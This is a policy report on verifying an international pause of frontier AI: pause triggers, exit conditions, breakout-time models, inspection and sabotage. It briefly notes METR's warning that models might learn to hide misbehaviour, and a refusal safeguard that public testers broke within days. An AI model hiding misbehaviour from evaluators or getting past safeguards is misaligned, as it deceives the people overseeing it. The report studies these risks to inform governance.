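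### Who decides that the limit has been reached

In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published an early design for a pause of this kind. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to create biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers would be told and would pause similar work. The first developer would investigate and add safeguards, and work would resume once the models met a safety threshold.

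They describe four versions, which give the decisions to different people:

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through agreed penalties | The developers together |
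| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept, because it would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone. If developers agreed to pause by contract, one of them could choose to pay the penalty and continue. An agreement among competitors to stop work might also break competition law. If each developer had its own auditor, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. Requiring a second auditor to repeat the test would make that harder.

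They leave others to define the danger threshold and what counts as a "similar" model, but they suggest making the standard for resuming stricter than the one for stopping. For instance, developers might have to stop if a model scored above 60 on a test of dangerous abilities, and could resume only when it scored below 40. With a single limit of 60, small measurement errors could repeatedly stop and restart the work.

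No auditor or regulator has authority over both American and Chinese companies. If a treaty council had to approve each pause and both governments had a veto, as they would under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, either could protect a company that had crossed the limit. The treaty could instead make the pause start automatically and require both governments to agree before cancelling it. That would give whoever ran the tests that trigger a pause a lot of power, so each government would want its own experts to check the results.

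Using several assessors spreads that power but does not remove the problem. The AI Futures Project proposes a ceiling on risk and would apply it to a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk of causing an AI takeover at 0.4, 0.8 and 3 percent, the average is 1.4 percent and the company has exceeded a 1 percent ceiling. If the rule used the middle estimate, 0.8 percent, the company could continue.

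### How a pause would end

Past treaties offer little guidance on when a pause has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had succeeded. Most have provisions for a country that wants to leave early.

Finke assumes that NATO members and China have capped the compute used for training and would raise the cap in stages. Finke grades possible conditions for raising it by whether they reflect the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave governments (sovereignty), and whether they have worked before (precedent). Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty.

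| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

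Anyone can check whether a pause's fixed end date has passed, but AI may be no safer by then. Companies that expected the pause to lapse could also spend its last year preparing to race.

A period without incidents is weak evidence for ending a pause too, because the models in use during the pause would be less capable than those that followed. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident deliberately. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to hide it.

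A safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, comes closest to answering whether a particular system or project is safe enough to go ahead. Assessors would need to agree on what "safe enough" means. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project's example ceiling, a 1 percent risk each month of a much worse disaster, is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

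They would also need tests whose results remain valid outside the laboratory. Finke describes an attempt to make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking the model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A council that had accepted the first result would have lifted a pause too soon.

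Nobody can yet write a reliable list of exit conditions, so Finke recommends deciding them later. The pause would last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If they could not agree, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. Similarly, countries agreed in the 1985 ozone convention to study the problem before they agreed on specific measures, but an AI agreement would impose limits from the start.

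The effect of a deadlocked vote may matter more than the voting rule. Under Finke's plan, the parties must agree to extend the pause, so a deadlock would presumably end it and favour whoever wanted to race. If the pause continued until everyone agreed to lift it, a deadlock would favour whoever was content to stay paused, perhaps because they were behind. Meanwhile, more efficient training methods would keep loosening the limit without any vote.

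Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI. Such clauses can cause disputes, though. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and many members still do not recognise its departure. But a government determined to leave would probably do so even without a clause, and a notice period might give the others some warning.

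## Would cheating be found in time to respond?

The IAEA sets its inspection schedule by how quickly a state could turn stolen material into weapon parts, so that inspectors can find a theft before the state finishes a bomb. An AI agreement would need a similar schedule. Nobody has seen an AI breakout, so any estimate of the time available to respond has to come from a model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published one in November 2026. In it, two countries, a leader and a follower about six months behind, agree to stop work on AI capabilities for three years while continuing safety research.

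### How long a cheater takes to catch up

In the model, a follower that secretly carries on while the leader waits advances in two ways. Its own research adds some progress each month. It also learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion and assumes closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion is therefore fast at first and slows down as there is less left to learn. In the simplest version, the follower draws level after

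*T*\* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months, where *G* is the gap, *a* is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose a follower is 100 points behind. Each month, its own research adds 3.4 points and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap. It starts by gaining 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that speed. It slows to about 10 points a month once half the gap is closed, and near the end almost all of its progress comes from its own research. The formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months, twice as long as the six-month lead suggests.

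These values reproduce the AI Futures Project's rough estimates of the American lead and how long China would need to catch up. Gan's full model also matches the 12 months, but it lets compute grow and better AI speed up research. The result depends heavily on how much the follower learns from the leader. A follower that had kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in only six months.

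### How much monitoring is enough

Each government in the model compares four outcomes. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to full control over what follows. A country that expects to survive with half the control therefore values the outcome at 3.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (*C*) | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
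| It cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time (*B*) | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (*R*) | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Successful cheating is worth 3.2 to a country, compared with 2.5 for cooperation. But if the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries end up in a race worth only 1.0. If the probability of timely discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. This falls to 2.5 when *p* is about 32 percent, so monitoring that would expose one breakout in three in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

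Gan connects this with the response window by measuring monitoring as *m*, the average number of times a month that it would reveal a breakout in progress. Over a window of *w* months, the chance of detecting the breakout at least once is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 percent, *m* must be at least *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln((*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) = 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. Countries therefore need more monitoring when the window is shorter.

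They also have to be willing to pay for it. If each unit of monitoring costs a country *η*, the country will accept no more than (*C* − *R*)/*η*, because beyond that point it would do better in a race. An agreement can therefore hold only if

*ξ*/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

When *η* is 27, the right-hand side is 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and the left-hand side is only 0.032, so the agreement can hold. The two sides become equal when the window falls to 6.9 months.

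Deterring a breakout is much easier than preventing one from succeeding. At the 32 percent threshold, a government that cheated anyway would get away with it about 68 percent of the time. That risk is tolerable if the other government calculates as the model assumes, but that government might overestimate its chance of staying hidden or value control more than the model assumes. If full control were worth 6 instead of 4, deterrence would require a 44 percent chance of discovery.

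A cautious government might want to hold a rival's chance of cheating undetected to 10 percent, which means a 90 percent chance of discovery. At the start of the pause, this would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does and would cost each country 5.2 for a gain of 1.5. Both countries would pay for at most about a 49 percent chance of discovery. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third as much before both would pay for a 90 percent chance. In this example, then, two countries could rationally sign an agreement that leaves each poorly protected against a rival that acts irrationally.

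### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The gap between the two countries stays the same throughout the pause, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. After two years, a country has 16 times as much compute, so a secret programme's own research would start four times as fast as on the first day. A country that began cheating then would need less time to reach the frozen frontier, even if both countries had followed the rules until that point.

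| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring to deter | Can the agreement hold? (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would think the agreement worth the cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't start at all. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would last only until month 10.9.

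Limits on chip production would make the window last longer, though better training methods would presumably still shorten it. Under Plan A, the number of data centres would keep growing during the deal, so the window would shrink faster.

A fixed deadline for detecting violations would also become too long as the pause went on. An inspectorate that promised to find any breakout within a year would be adequate on the first day. But a country that began cheating at month 12 would draw level in 8.6 months, so inspectors who found the programme after ten months would be too late despite meeting their deadline. The parties could shorten the deadline over time or schedule an earlier restart.

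Whistleblowers become less useful as the window shrinks. In the earlier example, a project known to 50 people had a 64 percent chance of exposure within a year. Within 5.7 months the chance falls to 38 percent, which is still above the 32 percent needed for deterrence. A project known to ten people would be less likely than that to be exposed even over a full year, so governments would need other ways to find it.

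The countries could also make cooperation more valuable by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research, if they could verify that they had done it. Gan estimates that the agreement would then last until month 25.5, because a pause that removed more danger would be worth more to both countries. Verifying the research might take little extra work if the same inspectors checked both the research and the pause.

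### What the dates depend on

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also a chosen number, and it covers money and staff but not any harm to a country's security from letting inspectors in. In the model, there are also no false alarms, and every finding is public and true. But the dispute over Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty lasted about six years, longer than any window in the table.

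The rivals may also be more evenly matched than in the baseline. A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause. No agreement could hold between such countries at the baseline cost of monitoring, but one could begin at half that cost, because the window would then need to be only about 3.5 months.

Drawing level with a paused rival might not achieve anything. When the two countries are at the same level, the follower's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full three years, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, this breakout fails and the leader needs no warning. The model treats drawing level as decisive, which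 would be correct if a country could use a temporary lead to disable its rival's programme or gain a lasting military advantage.

The threat to restart may not be credible either. In the table of payoffs, restarting is worth 1.0 to a country that discovers cheating and waiting is worth 0.6, so the country will restart. But those payoffs assume fairly mild dangers. Gan also tried the risks that the scenario implies, which are an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and a 2.3 percent chance after a full three-year pause. With those risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower win than join the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After about six months, safety research would have reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

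When Gan lowered the assumed risk of full-speed development from 75 to 25 percent, cooperation became worth so little that it ended almost immediately at the baseline monitoring cost. These results make "about 19 months" a poor guide for negotiators. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it held at every level of similarity between the two countries that Gan tried, provided there was a window to begin with.

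### Stopping earlier to gain more warning

The time available to respond also depends on how close developers are to dangerous AI when they stop. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. In September 2026, an advocate of a pause proposed a similar limit for AI based on "breakout time", the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. Governments would estimate this time and set the limit low enough to leave two or three years, so that a bad estimate might still leave one.

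A higher limit shortens the warning by more than it may seem, because capable models help build their successors, whereas enriched uranium does not help enrich the next batch. In Gan's model, a developer working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If a pause began at the halfway point, a cheater with the leader's resources would therefore need only about three months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists.

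Plan A's five-year halt is near the top of this range, so it relies on there being no serious covert project. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's argument that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That may be true while the open projects are advancing, but once they stop, a slow covert project has years to catch up.

Governments could set a stricter limit, but some existing models might already exceed it. Under the September proposal, developers would destroy the weights of those models if necessary. They could not recall weights they had already published, so the best public model sets the lowest practical limit. Governments could instead allow better models and fewer chips, which might give the same breakout time. Either choice would leave researchers with weaker models or less compute for the safety work that the pause is supposed to make possible.

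### Stolen and copied weights

A follower that stole the leader's best weights would close much of the gap at once. A trillion-parameter model's weights, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 2 terabytes and fit on one disk. Inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they can count chips.

The theft would not necessarily close the gap, since the thief might lack the methods needed to improve the model. But the thief could use the model as a researcher, which would speed up its work. In the worked example above, a theft that halved the gap would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. If the theft also doubled the pace of the follower's own research, catching up would take about five months, too short for the baseline agreement to hold.

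If the two countries become fully equal, Gan's original measure of the window falls to zero, because any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead isn't enough to win. Cooperation can't start if a six-month lead is decisive, but it lasts until month 12.4 if winning takes a 12-month lead.

A rival could copy a model by training its own on the model's answers, which is slower than stealing the model but harder to prevent. Most proposed pauses let companies keep serving customers, so the rival could pose as a customer to get those answers. Both sides would appear to have stopped while the gap between their capabilities narrowed. Gan's model excludes this possibility by assuming that neither country adopts anything that improves its capabilities during a pause.

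Better security would therefore give the leader more time to respond. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it only to 13.5. Protecting model weights and detecting customers who copy a model might help an agreement as much as further limits on chips.

### Restarting development

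In Gan's model, the other country responds to cheating by resuming its own work. This requires no force or outside permission, but it works only if the country can restart quickly. A one-month restart moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month restart moves it to month 10.9. If restarting took more than about five months, the agreement could not hold even on its first day.

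Governments therefore have to decide how thoroughly to dismantle their own programmes. The draft treaty would leave working chips intact, which would help a cheater but also help everyone else respond. A hardwired pause would replace those chips with ones that can't train frontier models, so a government that had complied might have little to restart with. But the cheater would also have fewer chips and need longer to catch up. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many old chips the cheater hid.

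Restarting also brings back the danger the pause was meant to avoid, so a government might reasonably look for a response that stops the cheater without starting a race.

### Sanctions and the treaty process

Scher and colleagues set out such a process in the draft treaty. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the treaty's governing council can share what it knows, hold technical meetings and consider an inspection. It can then order extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

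The deadlines are short enough to fit within any of Gan's windows. But the decisions that follow have no deadline, and either the United States or China could veto them.

Sanctions are also slow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Refusing to sell chips to a cheater would be more targeted, but a country that has prepared a breakout will already have the chips it needs. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity from the start adds only 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Sanctions might discourage a government that cares about trade, but they are unlikely to stop a breakout already under way.

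A country could also leave openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. A state that wanted to race would be very unlikely to comply, and the draft allows the other parties to act against it whether or not it has left.

### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable a rival's dangerous AI project rather than wait, because a bid for superintelligence would threaten them whether it succeeded or went out of control. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

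Their ladder of responses begins with spying on developers' messages and devices. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The victim might not notice, because training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, followed by missile strikes and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. The draft treaty permits similar "protective actions" as a last resort. A country with credible evidence could act alone, explaining its aims publicly and stopping once the threat had gone. The council would review its conduct afterwards.

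Sabotage has a clear advantage over restarting because it can lengthen the window for responding. It also has precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

But a saboteur has to know where the project is. An informant who reveals that a secret training run exists gives other governments a reason to resume AI development, but perhaps not a target. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM relies on states observing each other's progress and that its proponents underestimate how hard this is. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, notes that MAIM also assumes outsiders can detect some level of progress and intervene before it is too late. Both assumptions may fail for a covert project of a few thousand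 chips.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes another difficulty, which is that a regime based on sabotage needs laboratories secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. This would be hard to achieve, and the protection against theft that would preserve the response window could also keep out saboteurs. If projects became resistant to hacking, states could threaten them only with missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat the theft of weights as the same level of escalation as covert sabotage. But a state that had just lost its best model to a rival might conclude that a breakout was beginning.

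In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful task is to make those threats more stable. This is plausible, and inspections could help. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to persuade states to admit inspectors, who could show which data centres only serve customers and so make a mistaken attack less likely. Under a pause, sabotage would then be a fallback for cases where inspectors or spies had found a forbidden project and its owner refused to stop.

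Governments could also agree in advance on a way to disable each other's chips. Scher and colleagues suggest switches inside large clusters that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would act far faster than sanctions and with less risk than a missile strike. But each country would have to accept that a rival could switch off much of its economy's computing, and a switch at a declared site would not affect undeclared chips.

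## What secrets would inspection expose?

A country that admits inspectors takes a risk even if they can't switch anything off. To prove that it has stopped training new AI models, it may have to show a rival how it trained the old ones, or which data centres its armed forces use. Gan's estimate that an agreement could last about 19 months leaves out the damage these disclosures could do to each country's security. If that damage cancelled a third of what each country gained from cooperation, the agreement would end after about six months in Gan's model.

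### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries refuse inspections because inspectors who can detect a violation also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of cheating, incomplete because a country that wants to prove its compliance can let in more inspectors.

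An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. In a slightly simplified version of their model, the first requirement is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which it withdraws if it discovers cheating. *G* is the gain from successful arming and *k* is the cost of trying. If *λ* is 10 percent, *S* is 8, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, monitoring has to detect at least 44 percent of attempts.

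The second requirement sets a maximum detection rate. Suppose satellites alone detect 20 percent of attempts, every extra ten percentage points from inspections gives the inspecting side 1 unit of military advantage, and the deal collapses once that advantage exceeds 3 units. Inspections can then safely raise detection to 50 percent, and a deal is possible. If every extra ten points gives 1.5 units instead, the safe maximum is 40 percent, and no level of inspection satisfies both countries.

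Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office guarded Saddam, so inspections could also have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was still hiding weapons programmes, and the United States invaded in 2003.

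*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Such a rule would stop cheaters from hiding violations by refusing inspection, but a country protecting innocent secrets needs a chance to offer other evidence first.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its army and air force partly because they would have revealed how little equipment it had. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspectors.

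Coe and Vaynman's three case studies (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) cover arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off clearly mattered in all three, but it was not the only obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open to a deal before it matters how they would verify one. Coe and Vaynman also model arming as pure waste, so both sides have something to gain by stopping. AI development produces useful software and large profits, so both sides would lose something by pausing even if inspectors learned nothing they shouldn't.

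### Missiles, biotechnology and data centres

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, they learn more about things they weren't sent to inspect.

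| Technology | Can outsiders recognise the forbidden use? | How widespread is its use? | What inspection involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Usually | A few specialised uses | Satellites do much of the work, and visits reveal little else |
| Nuclear plants | Rarely, without going inside | A few uses, mostly at separate sites | Inspectors need close access but learn little about other forces |
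| Biotechnology | Rarely, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons | Much of industry | Inspectors need close access and may learn trade secrets |
| AI data centres | The building is visible, but its work is not | Much of the economy, and increasingly the armed forces | Inspectors need close access and may learn both trade and military secrets |

To verify a pause, inspectors would have to tell one civilian activity from another, such as training a model from serving customers with it, so even a country with no military AI would face the problem.

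Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the worst category, where inspectors need a lot of access and every visit risks exposing secrets. They suggest that limiting how countries use such technologies might work better than limiting the technologies themselves. Limits on use would come too late for a pause meant to prevent recursive self-improvement. In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks), Daley (2026) is more hopeful about large training clusters. He places them between missiles and biotechnology because they are physical installations that need thousands of chips and a lot of power. This seems right for clusters, but research on training methods is closer to biotechnology.

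Different uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s its missiles sat in silos while its space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and the two countries could agree on limits without inspectors. Governments could try to make the uses of AI easier to tell apart too. Inference-only chips would make a data centre that serves customers easier to recognise, and moving military work to separate buildings would leave fewer secrets for inspectors to discover in civilian ones.

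### What an inspector could learn from a training cluster

Suppose inspectors want to confirm that nobody is training a frontier model on a declared cluster of 100,000 chips. Everything they might ask for would also reveal other information.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips and the connections between them | Whether the site could carry out a large run | How fast the country could mobilise compute, and where a saboteur should strike |
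| Records of power, chip use and faults | Whether undeclared work could fit in | The timing of major experiments and the reliability of the chips |
| Data passing between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Parts of the model's weights and the way the developer organises a run |
| Code, training data and checkpoints | Whether inspectors can reproduce the run | The complete weights and the training methods |
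| Users' requests and the model's answers | Whether the chips really serve customers | Military and intelligence work, and customers' private information |

A model's weights may be the most valuable secret an inspection could expose, but their size makes them easier to protect. A hidden device leaking one megabyte a second would need 23 days to copy the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model, giving the host time to notice. An inspector could memorise a better training method, which might fit on a single page.

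Leaked methods could also undermine the pause. In the simple version of Gan's formula, a follower that learned from the leader twice as fast would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. Inspections meant to give governments more warning could therefore leave them with less time to respond. Plan A avoids this kind of theft by requiring developers to publish their methods, but a covert project could then use the published methods too.

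Military data centres present a harder choice. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants but none of its military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information for a later attack. They defend this gap by arguing that Iran might have refused a more intrusive deal and that imperfect monitoring can be enough. Exempting military AI clusters would be riskier. Iran could not build a bomb at a military base without nuclear material, which inspectors were watching elsewhere, but a military cluster with enough chips could train a frontier model on its own. Governments could instead agree to keep the number of chips at military sites small and let inspectors count them without examining what they run.

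### Ways to let inspectors see less

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. Concrete claims also help to protect secrets. Inspectors could use fairly narrow evidence to check that no run at a site exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in a given month, but they would have to read almost everything to check that a company was not pursuing superintelligence.

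Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Most proposals for protecting secrets fit roughly under one of these, since they rely on human inspectors, cryptography or special equipment. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

**Managed access.** The host and the inspectors agree in advance on what the inspectors may see. Under New START, for example, crews put soft covers over their warheads. At a data centre, the host could turn off screens and cover unrelated equipment while inspectors counted chips and checked cables. This needs no new technology. Some protection is clearly necessary, because *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), also by Vaynman, reports that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff. But anything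 covered is a possible hiding place. If a host could keep 5 percent of a 100,000-chip site closed, the 5,000 chips there could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about six days. The host would need to offer some other check on the closed area, such as a separate power meter.

**Information barriers.** An information barrier is a machine that makes a sensitive measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and displays only the result, such as a green or red light. The INF Treaty used something similar at Votkinsk, where a sensor could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but it then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections, which included the sensor.

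That sensor is good evidence that two hostile states can agree on such a device. Warheads are a harder case, and in 2021 Vaynman described information barriers for them as a subject of research and development. For AI, the equivalent would be a network tap connected to a sealed computer that reported only whether the traffic matched the declared work. Checking for that match is much harder than recognising a missile by its size, and engineers have not yet built many of the necessary parts or tested them against a determined attacker.

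**Jointly built equipment.** The host might suspect that a sealed computer contained a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors might suspect that the host had rigged it to falsely report compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices that both sides have vetted and small computing clusters that both can physically secure. The two countries could, for instance, build ten identical devices and each dismantle a few at random. If one country had tampered with two of the ten, the other would have a 78 percent chance of opening at least one of those two by dismantling five, though its engineers would still have to recognise the tampering. To prove that a device collects nothing extra, its designers may also have to explain how it works, which could help a cheater evade it.

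A neutral international inspectorate could see both sides' secrets and report only whether they were complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off, provided both countries trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep spies out. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq.

**Cryptographic proof.** Zero-knowledge proofs and similar methods could reduce the need for trust. A Lawfare article suggests that the United States and China could use them to check an AI treaty. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on the website of China's Tsinghua University, says that cryptography can already provide such proofs. The two articles suggest the approach has some appeal in both countries.

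Cryptographic proofs can verify individual computations without exposing secrets, but they cover only declared work, and the "hollow" model mentioned earlier passed them easily. The UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic provided some practical experience with confidential testing using secure chips. For warheads, researchers have studied physical zero-knowledge proofs, which would confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their design.

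### Does better analysis help spies as much as inspectors?

Daley argues that AI will improve both detection and espionage. A program that can find a forbidden training run in power readings and chip records might also work out a laboratory's experiment schedule, especially if it can combine those records with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. A country also has to worry about what future AI could learn from records its rival has kept. The country may respond by providing less data, which makes the rival less certain and more likely to demand access. Better monitoring technology could then make an agreement harder to reach.

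Detailed records are a serious risk because nobody can be sure what a better program might find in them. A meter that takes a reading every second produces about 32 million readings a year. But no program can recover information that was never in the data. One yes-or-no answer a month gives a rival only 12 answers a year, too few to contain a model's weights. A country can therefore limit the damage by restricting what leaves the site, even if it can't predict how good its rival's analysts will become.

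Better technology can also help inspectors more than spies. The INF sensor made violations easier to detect while keeping the details of other missiles secret. Better satellites also help, because the host does not have to let anyone in. Vaynman expects such improvements to make agreements more likely. Daley's argument is strongest when inspectors collect large amounts of raw data and analyse it elsewhere.

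Even yes-or-no answers can expose a secret if inspectors can keep changing the question. Suppose they could ask whether a company was using more than a certain number of chips for its main experiment, and choose a new number each time. By halving the remaining range with each question, they could find any exact figure up to a million in 20 questions.

Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, so the host does not have to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. Technical experts would establish what each device could reveal and measure how much leaked when someone asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other information. The agreement would limit how long inspectors could keep data and give the host records of how they had used it. Filterability extends Vaynman's idea of "demonstrable control",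 under which the host can confirm what a monitoring tool can collect and what it has collected.

Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether filterability would work for a whole inspection system against a state trying to defeat it. Filterability also can't restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

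Filtering also makes disputes harder to settle. If a sealed computer ran 1,000 checks a month and wrongly reported a mismatch in 1 percent of them, the host would face about ten false accusations each month. Inspectors might need to see the protected details to find out what went wrong. The parties would have to agree in advance on a sequence of further checks, perhaps starting with a second device and ending with a visit under managed access.

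Some doubt would always remain, and opponents of an agreement could use it to demand more access than the other side would accept. During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how useful it was in practice depended on the geology and on whether the country could hide the construction work.

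Daley therefore wants developers, chip makers and security experts to test monitoring equipment before governments commit to positions. They would measure what it detects, what it leaks and how quickly it warns. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI testing would need much shorter rounds and could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

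## Would AI companies and governments accept a verified pause?

By early December 2026, no company or government had agreed to a pause that others could check. American companies had taken some steps towards one. Most of their leaders had said that AI development should slow down, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their own work, and Anthropic had given outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk staff. The American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it.

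### What the companies have endorsed

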